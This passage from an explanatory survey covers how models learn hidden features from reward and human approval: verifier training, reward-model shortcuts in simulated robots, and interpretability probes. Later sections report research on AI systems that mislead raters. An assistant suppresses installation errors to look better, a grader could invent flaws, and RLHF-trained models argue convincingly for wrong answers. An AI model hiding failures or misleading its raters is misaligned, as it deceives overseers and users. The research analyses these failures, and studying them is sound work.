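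That contrast exaggerates what training on verdicts added, because the untrained Instruct model already scored 63.8 when it could write out its reasoning. Fan and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a better comparison, keeping the reward but asking the model for labels without reasoning. The model started at 47.5 and gained 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning, and its verdicts got worse. Written reasoning clearly mattered, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Without reasoning, the model's responses to a given solution were almost identical, so the training method had little to compare.

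The model's improvement at finding errors does not seem to come from getting better at maths. The Instruct model's accuracy stayed at 53.3% on one recent competition and fell from 36.4% to 31.8% on another. Fan and colleagues also trained the same starting model to solve problems itself, rewarding correct final answers. Its F1 for finding errors ended at 62.8, slightly below where it began. The improvement therefore seems to depend on rewarding correct judgments of other solutions rather than correct answers, though the two training runs used different problems.

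Two annotators with PhD-level training read the Instruct model's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them. It explained the error accurately in 38 of those 47, but not in the other nine.

Similar evidence comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trained a solver and a judge together. The judge had to assess every step, but apart from a score for format, its reward depended only on its final verdict. The judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a standard chat model of the same size and family. In a simpler task, the solver joined the last letters of a list of words, so a program could generate the correct result of every step. The judge's step labels improved throughout training on this task, although it was never rewarded for them. When the researchers stopped training the solver, the judge soon stopped improving too,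 presumably because its training no longer covered new kinds of solution.

### Where the link weakens

The bound suggests that the effect should be weaker when step labels are less informative about the verdict. ProcessBench reports how often solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, which lets us estimate how informative the labels are. The figures below, derived from its counts, show how much uncertainty about the final answer remains if we know only whether a solution has any wrong step. Full step labels could reduce that uncertainty further, so these figures are upper limits on the last term of the bound.

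| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step | Uncertainty left, at most | F1, Instruct | F1, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% | 0.11 bits | 64.8 → 84.6 | 52.1 → 89.5 |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 0.37 bits | 68.7 → 82.6 | 70.1 → 87.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.53 bits | 63.6 → 74.5 | 59.5 → 83.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 0.70 bits | 58.1 → 69.0 | 59.4 → 80.0 |

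Gains were largest on school maths, where the steps nearly determine the answer. But both models also improved by more than 10 points on Omni-MATH, where the bound may guarantee almost nothing. If the last term is 0.70 bits, the bound is positive only when fewer than about 5% of verdicts are wrong, even if the verdict starts with a full bit of uncertainty. One reason for the Omni-MATH gains may be that all the training solutions came from MATH, where the steps and the answer are more closely linked, and what the models learned about checking carried over to harder problems.

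The link between judging an outcome correctly and finding the error is even weaker for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by searching the web or using other software tools. A robot might fail to put the milk away because it never opened the fridge, even though no step it took was wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of step labelling for such tasks, has a neutral label for reasonable steps that make little difference, such as a search that finds nothing useful. Fan and colleagues trained models on verdicts about whether tasks had succeeded, then measured how often the models found the first wrong step. The Instruct model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.0% and the Thinking model's from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model gained 4.5 points on average, but it gained 17.2 points on one group of tasks and lost 3.2 on another. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to failures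 caused by missing actions or thin evidence, which leave no clearly wrong step to find.

A model may also learn to get the verdict right without checking the steps. In an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy rose quickly, while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A related model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning system improved on both measures and kept those gains, so the result depends partly on the starting model. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses begin to get shorter. They report that this helps, and it requires no step labels.

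In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real, and included its rating in the reward. The average quality of the first model's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. A reward based on scores alone would therefore not have reflected the improvement. However, the second model's ratings were used both in training and to measure quality, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

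The evidence closest to ordinary approval comes from human preferences, and in one such study, rewarding a model for correct verdicts didn't teach it more of the reasons behind them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used data in which people had compared two chatbot answers and written down their reasons. They trained a model to list reasons and then choose an answer, rewarding it only for making the same choice as the human. The share of human reasons that the model recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Also rewarding the model for matching the human's reasons raised the share recovered to 37%, yet the two versions predicted the choices almost equally well. The measure is imperfect, because a model may notice a real flaw that the human didn't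 write down, but that doesn't explain why the share recovered fell.

One explanation is that a choice between two answers is easy to guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 26% to 44% of correct choices by three named models came with flawed critiques. But TIPS also uses two-way verdicts, so guessing can't be the full explanation. The terms of the bound suggest a better one. A shortcut such as length may predict the choice with little reasoning, and a list of reasons may not settle the choice because people weigh the same reasons differently. In school maths, by contrast, one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

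### Summing over the reasoning

Statisticians have a more general way to describe training that rewards only the end of a chain of reasoning. They call a quantity that affects the data but is not recorded in them a *latent variable*. A typical maths dataset contains a question $x$ and a correct answer $a^*$, but not the reasoning $z$ that connects them. A model could reach the answer in many ways, so its total chance of doing so is a sum over every piece of reasoning it might write:

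$$\pi(a^* \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model checks its work 25% of the time. It has an 80% chance of answering correctly when it checks and a 20% chance when it guesses instead. Its overall chance is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. Checking contributes 0.20 of this, so 57% of right answers follow a check, compared with 25% of all answers. Training on right answers can therefore make checking more common without anyone labelling it. In TIPS, the answer is the verdict on somebody else's solution.

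The obvious objective is to maximise the logarithm of the total chance, but there are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up, and a few samples give a biased estimate of the gradient. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, instead maximise a quantity that can't exceed it:

$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) \ \ge\ \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives their method its name, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization). In the example, using natural logarithms, the left side is −1.05 and the right side is −1.26. For a sampled piece of reasoning, the training update is

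$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)$$

The first term is reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a piece of reasoning is the log-probability of the correct answer given that reasoning. The second is supervised training on the answer, with the reasoning as context. A refined version averages the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm, which brings the two sides of the inequality closer.

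A reward of 1 for an exact match with the correct answer, and 0 otherwise, has an average value of $p$, the model's total chance of giving that answer. Maximizing $p$ leads to the same best policy as maximizing $\log p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two objectives. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times that of $p$, so the logarithm multiplies the weight of a question with a 1% chance of success by 100, and the weight of one with a 50% chance by 2. On competition maths problems, Tang and colleagues found that the refined version of JEPO did about as well on new questions as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. JEPO can also learn from written proofs, which are hard to check automatically. But it needs a correct answer for every question, so it can't learn from a thumbs up alone.

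The sum counts a careful check and a lucky guess equally if they make the answer equally likely, so the reasoning doesn't have to be sound or even informative. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that models rewarded for the log-probability of the correct answer at first wrote less reasoning. On maths problems with short answers, the reasoning later grew longer again. On tasks with long, open-ended answers, it stayed very short, and the models did about as well as models trained to answer without reasoning. Attempts to keep the reasoning long made the results worse.

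## Why predicting approval does not prove that the feature was learned

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they kept out of its training data. These normally come from the same source as the training data, so a reward model that judges evenings by the tidiness of the counter will do about as well in the test as in training.

The shortcut matters once the policy starts to train, because reinforcement learning makes highly scored behaviour more common, including behaviour the rater hardly ever saw. In a small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a base model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, say a confident tone, which only the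 bad answer has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

If we draw pairs of different answers from the base model, about 92% of them consist of the good answer and the mediocre one, which the reward model ranks correctly. It gets every pair with the bad answer wrong, but those are only 8% of the total. Now suppose training finds the best policy for these scores, with a penalty for differing from the base model. The probability of answer $y$ is then

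$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $r$ is the score and a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty.

| Policy | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

A little training improves the answers, and more training makes them much worse than they were at the start. The reward model is the same in every row, and so is its 92% accuracy on the original pairs.

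### Three robots with accurate reward models

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured this effect on simulated robots. One had to touch a target with the tip of its arm, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program, rather than a human, picked the better of two trajectories, using a true reward that programmers had written for each task. To get trajectories of varying quality, the researchers took a policy that already did the task well and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They trained the reward models on all 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories and tested them on 1,770 pairs from 60 others. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

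| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reward models' inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward, so the relevant features were computable but unlabelled. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the successful one (277 versus 124 in the feeding task, for example), so the problem was not simply that reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour.

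The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward, and spinning produced speeds far above any in those data. On the test pairs, the reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a very high score to a folded arm that was spinning fast.

In the feeding example, let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from the front of the head to the back, with 0 at the mouth and negative numbers in front of the face. If we ignore the food, the true reward falls with distance from the mouth, as $-\lvert d\rvert$. The learned reward instead behaved roughly like $d$, increasing even after the spoon passed the mouth.

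| Spoon position $d$ | True reward $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned reward $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | −30 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 (at the mouth) | 0 | 0 |
| +20 (behind the mouth) | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree everywhere in front of the face, where most of the training trajectories stayed. Past the mouth, the learned reward keeps rising, so it encourages the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head. Even a comparison that included a position behind the mouth might not have exposed the error. Both rewards are higher at +20 than at −30, and they disagree only when the position behind the mouth is further from it than the one in front, as with +20 and −10.

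More comparisons of the same kind raised the success rate in feeding from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with all 52,326. In reaching and itch scratching, the rate never rose above 0.100. The researchers also tested a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. For this robot, the larger datasets produced a reward model that roughly agreed with the true reward. Itch scratching was much harder because the reward model had to combine position, force and previous contact to recognise a scratch.

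### Distractors, noise and larger models

A *distractor* is an input that has no effect on the true reward but may correlate with it. In the reaching task, the distractors included joint angles and speeds. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors in the reward model's input, and improved greatly when the researchers removed them all. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model had misused an input that did affect the true reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

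Mistakes by the simulated rater also made the policies worse, often without lowering test accuracy. In one setting, the rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and in another it erred mostly on close calls. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than a model that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Frei and colleagues proved that a network can learn a rule despite corrupted labels, but their result applies to new examples of the same kind as the training data, and a policy can produce examples of a different kind.

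Larger reward models helped consistently only on the feeding task, and only with the largest dataset. Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. A larger network's reward was slightly closer than a smaller one's on the behaviours in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the behaviours that the policy reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). All these networks were tiny and started from random weights, so the result may not hold for reward models built from large language models.

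In these experiments the rater's choices follow a known reward, but human raters can also misjudge the behaviour they see. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an earlier study in which human evaluators' scores for a language model rose by 9.4 after RLHF, while its true performance fell by 1.8. A reward model that predicted those evaluators perfectly would also have given the language model higher scores after its performance fell.

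The policy can also learn a shortcut of its own, even when the reward is perfect. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin is always on the right, and agents can learn to run right instead of going to the coin. The reward comes from the game itself, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the shortcut.

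### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to collect comparisons for which the shortcut and the real feature would predict different preferences. The feeding robot needed more examples of spoons behind the head. One way to get such examples is to keep asking for feedback while the policy trains, which helped Christiano and colleagues in Atari. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this, again with a simulated rater. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and continued training. The policy remained poor even though test error stayed very low. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it shows that interactive feedback does not always solve the problem. It can also require a lot of human labor. With 324 old trajectories, each round would require 3,285 new comparisons, or about three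 to five hours of work at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

Better-chosen questions should reduce the human time needed. *CRED* (2026) samples several reward functions that might explain the rater's answers so far, trains a policy for each, and looks for the most informative pair of resulting trajectories. If one candidate reward used $d$ and another used $-\lvert d\rvert$, their policies would put the spoon in different places, and the rater's choice would show which was wrong. The method requires training several policies to generate questions, and it can't test a reward function that nobody included among the candidates.

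A more varied group of raters might also help. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can recover the features shared by all raters if the raters differ enough and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features. If one owner cares about fresh milk and a tidy counter, and another cares about fresh milk and a quiet robot, the only shared feature is fresh milk. But if every owner also likes a tidy counter, the method will treat tidiness as part of what they really want. The guarantee also assumes that all raters care about every genuine feature. The experiments tested a different case, in which developers already have a measure of the shortcut, such as the length of an answer.

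Removing irrelevant inputs is easy for a robot with a short list of sensor readings, if somebody knows which readings are irrelevant. It is harder with text, because length and tone aren't separate inputs that a developer can delete. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) notes that labels for such spurious attributes are often hard to get. Many methods for correcting reward models also depend on a list of shortcuts chosen in advance, according to *DynaCF* (2026), so they can miss shortcuts that aren't on the list.

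Raters can instead give a reason with each choice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), robots that learned from comparisons with reasons relied less on distractors than robots that used existing methods. Giving reasons takes more of the rater's time. It also means that the robot no longer learns from choices alone, because a reason such as "the milk went back sooner" names the feature to look for.

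In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach a robot the feature itself. To teach a robot arm how close a cup is to a laptop, a person holds the arm above the laptop and slowly moves it away. This movement is called a *feature trace*, and the robot assumes only that the feature decreases along it. Every pair of positions in the trace then gives a comparison, and the robot trains a network on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. A trace of 31 positions, about the average in their experiments, gives 465 comparisons. Once the robot has learned the feature, it needs much less feedback to learn how much the person cares about it.

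People familiar with the method could teach simple features to a real robot arm with as few as four traces. The researchers then asked 12 volunteers to teach three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces for each. When the robot lacked only one feature, the volunteers' traces led to more accurate rewards than a standard method that learned everything from expert demonstrations. When the robot had to learn all its features from the volunteers, the traces had no reliable advantage. The volunteers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In practice, the teacher must first realise that a feature is missing and then find a way to demonstrate it. This kind of teaching is a good way to build a better robot, but it gives the robot information that approval alone does not.

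### Checking what the network learned

Researchers can test the trained policy in new situations, but they can also look for the feature in a network's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small language models to write positive film reviews. People had previously rated thousands of words from −4 to +4, and a program scored each text by adding up the ratings of its words. The policy received only the total score, so each word's rating was a latent feature.

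The researchers then trained probes to predict each word's rating from the model's activations. The predictions had the correct sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they hardly captured the order of the ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none, was between 0.02 and 0.09 in the three models. At 0.09, a probe puts only about 55% of word pairs in the right order.

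Other probes, on models trained directly on preferences between chatbot replies, distinguished good replies from bad ones at least 99.8% of the time. This test was easier because another language model had rewritten the replies to be clearly better or worse. The activations strongly distinguished good from bad, but the film-review probes detected little of the finer differences in the ratings. The researchers compared the film-review probes against a probe with random weights, not the same probe on the base model, so the results can't show how much of the distinction came from training on feedback.

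Looking at the preference data can reveal possible shortcuts before anyone trains a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes data using a few features from a longer list. They trained it on the differences between paired chatbot answers in seven feedback datasets. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words. The features predicted the raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

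The method found a likely shortcut in a dataset called Community Alignment. Raters were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Most of the raters were in the political centre or on the left, and the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could fit the same choices by giving a low score to any mention of sustainability.

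In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would get 25%. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 examples with the strongest refusal feature raised this to 46.2%, without measurably harming the model's other abilities. So changing the votes on examples with this feature changed what the reward model learned. But the original model had accurately learned a preference that its developers might not want, rather than taking a shortcut.

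Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to analyse the reward model itself. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied one to reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and identified 32 safety-related features among 16,384. They reversed the labels on the training pairs in which these features differed most, then trained new reward models. The new models were much worse at judging safety but almost no worse at judging ordinary chat. The features had therefore helped locate the examples that taught the model about safety, although the experiment changed the training data rather than the features themselves.

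To find out whether a reward model uses a feature, researchers need to change the model's activations and measure the effect on the score. The score is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, but the parts with the largest contributions don't necessarily matter most. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on two reward models with 8 billion parameters by replacing the activations of each part with those from the other answer in the pair. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison, a part in the last layer contributed 5.6 points to the score, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a part in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf used only three comparisons for each model, and changing an early layer disturbs everything after it, so a large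 effect doesn't prove that the layer represents the relevant feature. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer a part's causal effect from its contribution to the score.

A more selective test removes a single feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, including some of the best publicly available ones. They averaged a model's activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction $p$ in the model's activations that represents length. They then removed it from any activation $h$:

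$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the direction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model. It also reduced the opposite bias in several newer models, which sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had tried too hard to stop them from favouring length. Average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the models had been using length but didn't need it to judge most answers. When Fein and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, removing the direction slightly raised the share of correct choices, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

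The same method failed when the shortcut was agreement with the user. The researchers took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this preference but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Users are often right, so agreement is a useful clue to correctness as well as a shortcut, and the models' activations did not separate the two.

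## When the rater or the model cannot see the feature

In the three robot experiments, the reward models had all the information they needed and still learned the wrong reward. Tien and colleagues also ran the feeding task with a reward model whose input included the robot's spoon and arm but left out the food. The simulated rater's choices depended on what happened to the food on the spoon.

### Food that the robot could not see

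| Reward used to train the policy | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons, food visible | 126.1 | 0.973 |
| Learned from comparisons, food hidden | −120.8 | 0.040 |
| True reward, food hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 0.990 |

The success rate with full information was only 0.603 in the main experiment, so the 0.973 may depend on details of the set-up, but both figures are far above 0.040. With the food hidden, the robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth, but the food fell off. The reward model had also given weight to a joint angle and two parts of the robot's action that were unrelated to the true reward.

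The last row seems surprising, since that policy couldn't see the food either. But the simulator kept track of the food and used it to calculate the reward. If the robot tilted the spoon and spilled the food, the reward fell, and training made the tilt less likely. Let $x$ be what the robot can see, $a$ its action and $u$ what happens to the food. For a single decision, the policy learns from the average

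$$\bar R(x,a) = \sum_u P(u \mid x,a)\,R(x,u,a)$$

The policy can learn which actions have a high average without access to $u$. The simulator recalculates $u$ on every attempt, so the average reflects how the robot's current movements affect the food.

A reward model that doesn't receive information about the food also learns an average, but it averages over the trajectories the rater compared, and that average stays the same when the policy changes. Suppose a delivered spoonful is worth 10 and an empty spoon at the mouth is worth −10. In the rated trajectories, 90% of the spoons that reached the mouth still had food on them, so a reward model given only the spoon's position assigns a spoon at the mouth a value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. The policy then finds a faster, jerkier movement that spills the food 95% of the time. The true average is now −9, but the reward model still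 gives 8.

The reward model could in principle have learned to penalise jerky movements, because its input included the robot's actions, but it would have needed enough comparisons in which such movements caused spills. It also scored each moment separately, so a jerk couldn't lower the score for a spoon at the mouth two seconds later.

Holding the spoon steady is the right action throughout, so the policy could succeed without tracking whether any food had spilled. Its success rate of 0.990 is therefore not evidence that it represented the food. The household robot that switches on at nine has a harder task, because its best action depends on whether the milk is sour, which it can't see. Even with a perfect reward, it could learn only the best single action for milk with a 30% chance of being sour.

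So the reward model needs access to whatever the rater's choices depend on, even if the policy does not need it. But access may not be enough. In the itch-scratching task, where nothing was hidden, the policy improved greatly only when the researchers added an input directly indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

### What the rater believes happened

Now suppose that the model sees everything and the rater sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this case mathematically. Let $s$ be everything that happened in a trajectory, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part that she sees. She doesn't know $s$, so she considers each trajectory $s'$ that might have produced what she saw, gives it a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and averages their values:

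$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ rather than $G$, apart from an irrelevant constant. For example, the robot's owner sees a photograph of a clean counter and a closed fridge, and thinks the milk is 80% likely to be fresh. If an evening with fresh milk is worth 10 to her and an evening with sour milk is worth −10, every evening that produces this photograph gets a score of 6, even if the milk is sour.

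The rater overestimates a trajectory when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$ and underestimates it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. The paper uses these errors to define two kinds of failure, each by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the rater overestimate more on average and so looks better to her. It shows *overjustification* if it makes her underestimate less on average but has a lower true value. The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning, but instead spends the whole hour describing the work. The adviser gets a more accurate impression of the work, but the student gets no help with what to do next.

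The central theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose that standard RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly best, and that the truly best policy looks worse to the rater. The RLHF policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the rater's eyes, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ her average overestimation and underestimation. Then

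$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The RLHF policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. Either its $E^+$ is higher or its $E^-$ is lower.

### Installing software for someone who reads only the log

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, it loses 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

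If the log shows only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. The table shows two situations, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly, and a rater who sees this log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, CUDA has a 10% chance of installing correctly, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

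| After installing the driver | True value, first case | Rater's estimate, first case | True value, second case | Rater's estimate, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the rater values the doubtful log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it raises her estimate by 2 points. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to suppress errors, although showing them is actually better. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates by 1.5 points on average. With these values, hiding a failure raises her estimate whenever her suspicion is below five sixths.

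Making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem. In the second case, the assistant should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the rater now assumes that a failure was hidden. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to overjustify: it attempts the installation with errors showing, which proves that it is hiding nothing but has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. No level of suspicion would make RLHF teach the assistant to stop, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while suppressing errors produces it only when the installation fails.

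In another of the paper's examples, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical work, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An ordinary, quiet installation is best, but RLHF never trains the assistant to choose it, because a quiet success looks the same as not trying, and a failure appears in the log. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and an unwanted long log carries a 1-point penalty, a rater who thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success trains the assistant to produce the long log. A more trusting rater trains it to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway.

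The researchers used formulas as the raters and tested the predictions by training reward models on the formulas' choice probabilities. In the CUDA example, the trained policy switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted. The theory assumes that raters correctly estimate average values from their beliefs and make errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers consider these assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the theory predicts.

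### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

These definitions don't require a model to understand the rater. The assistant can add the error-suppressing characters to every command before it knows whether the installation will fail. A more capable model might represent both what happened and what the rater will think happened. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains the difference using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

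| What happened | Camera shows | Diamond is there | Rater believes it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose people train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" It could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, which the 2021 report calls a *direct translator*. Or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would answer, which the report calls a *human simulator*. If the training examples include only the first two rows, both methods give answers that are marked correct every time. If they also include the third row, people who trust the picture will mark the truthful answer as wrong, so their ratings will favour the human simulator.

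This limits what we can infer from the TIPS experiments about ordinary approval. Their labels marked whether an answer was really correct, which corresponds to the column for whether the diamond is there, while a human rating corresponds to the last column. Training on ratings encourages a model to represent the fact only where that helps it predict or influence the rater's belief.

A misleading policy may still need to encode the fact it hides. For example, a policy that puts up a picture only after a theft has to detect the theft first. Its activations could contain the feature that people care about, even though its behaviour conceals it. To give accurate ratings, people would have to extract this information from the model, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes as an unsolved problem to do reliably.

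### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People judged outputs from the model before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

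The researchers used three training signals. Two were reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on public votes between chatbots. The third, used for programs, was an automatic check that gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The last column below counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

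| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* describes the result in the middle row. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong programs often passed all the tests that the human judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the judges tried.

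Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe on the model's activations. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. Wen's team had trained the probe on "yes" and "no" answers to whether the AI was helpful, and that distinction may have little to do with whether a program works. The failure therefore doesn't show that the RLHF models lacked any representation of correctness.

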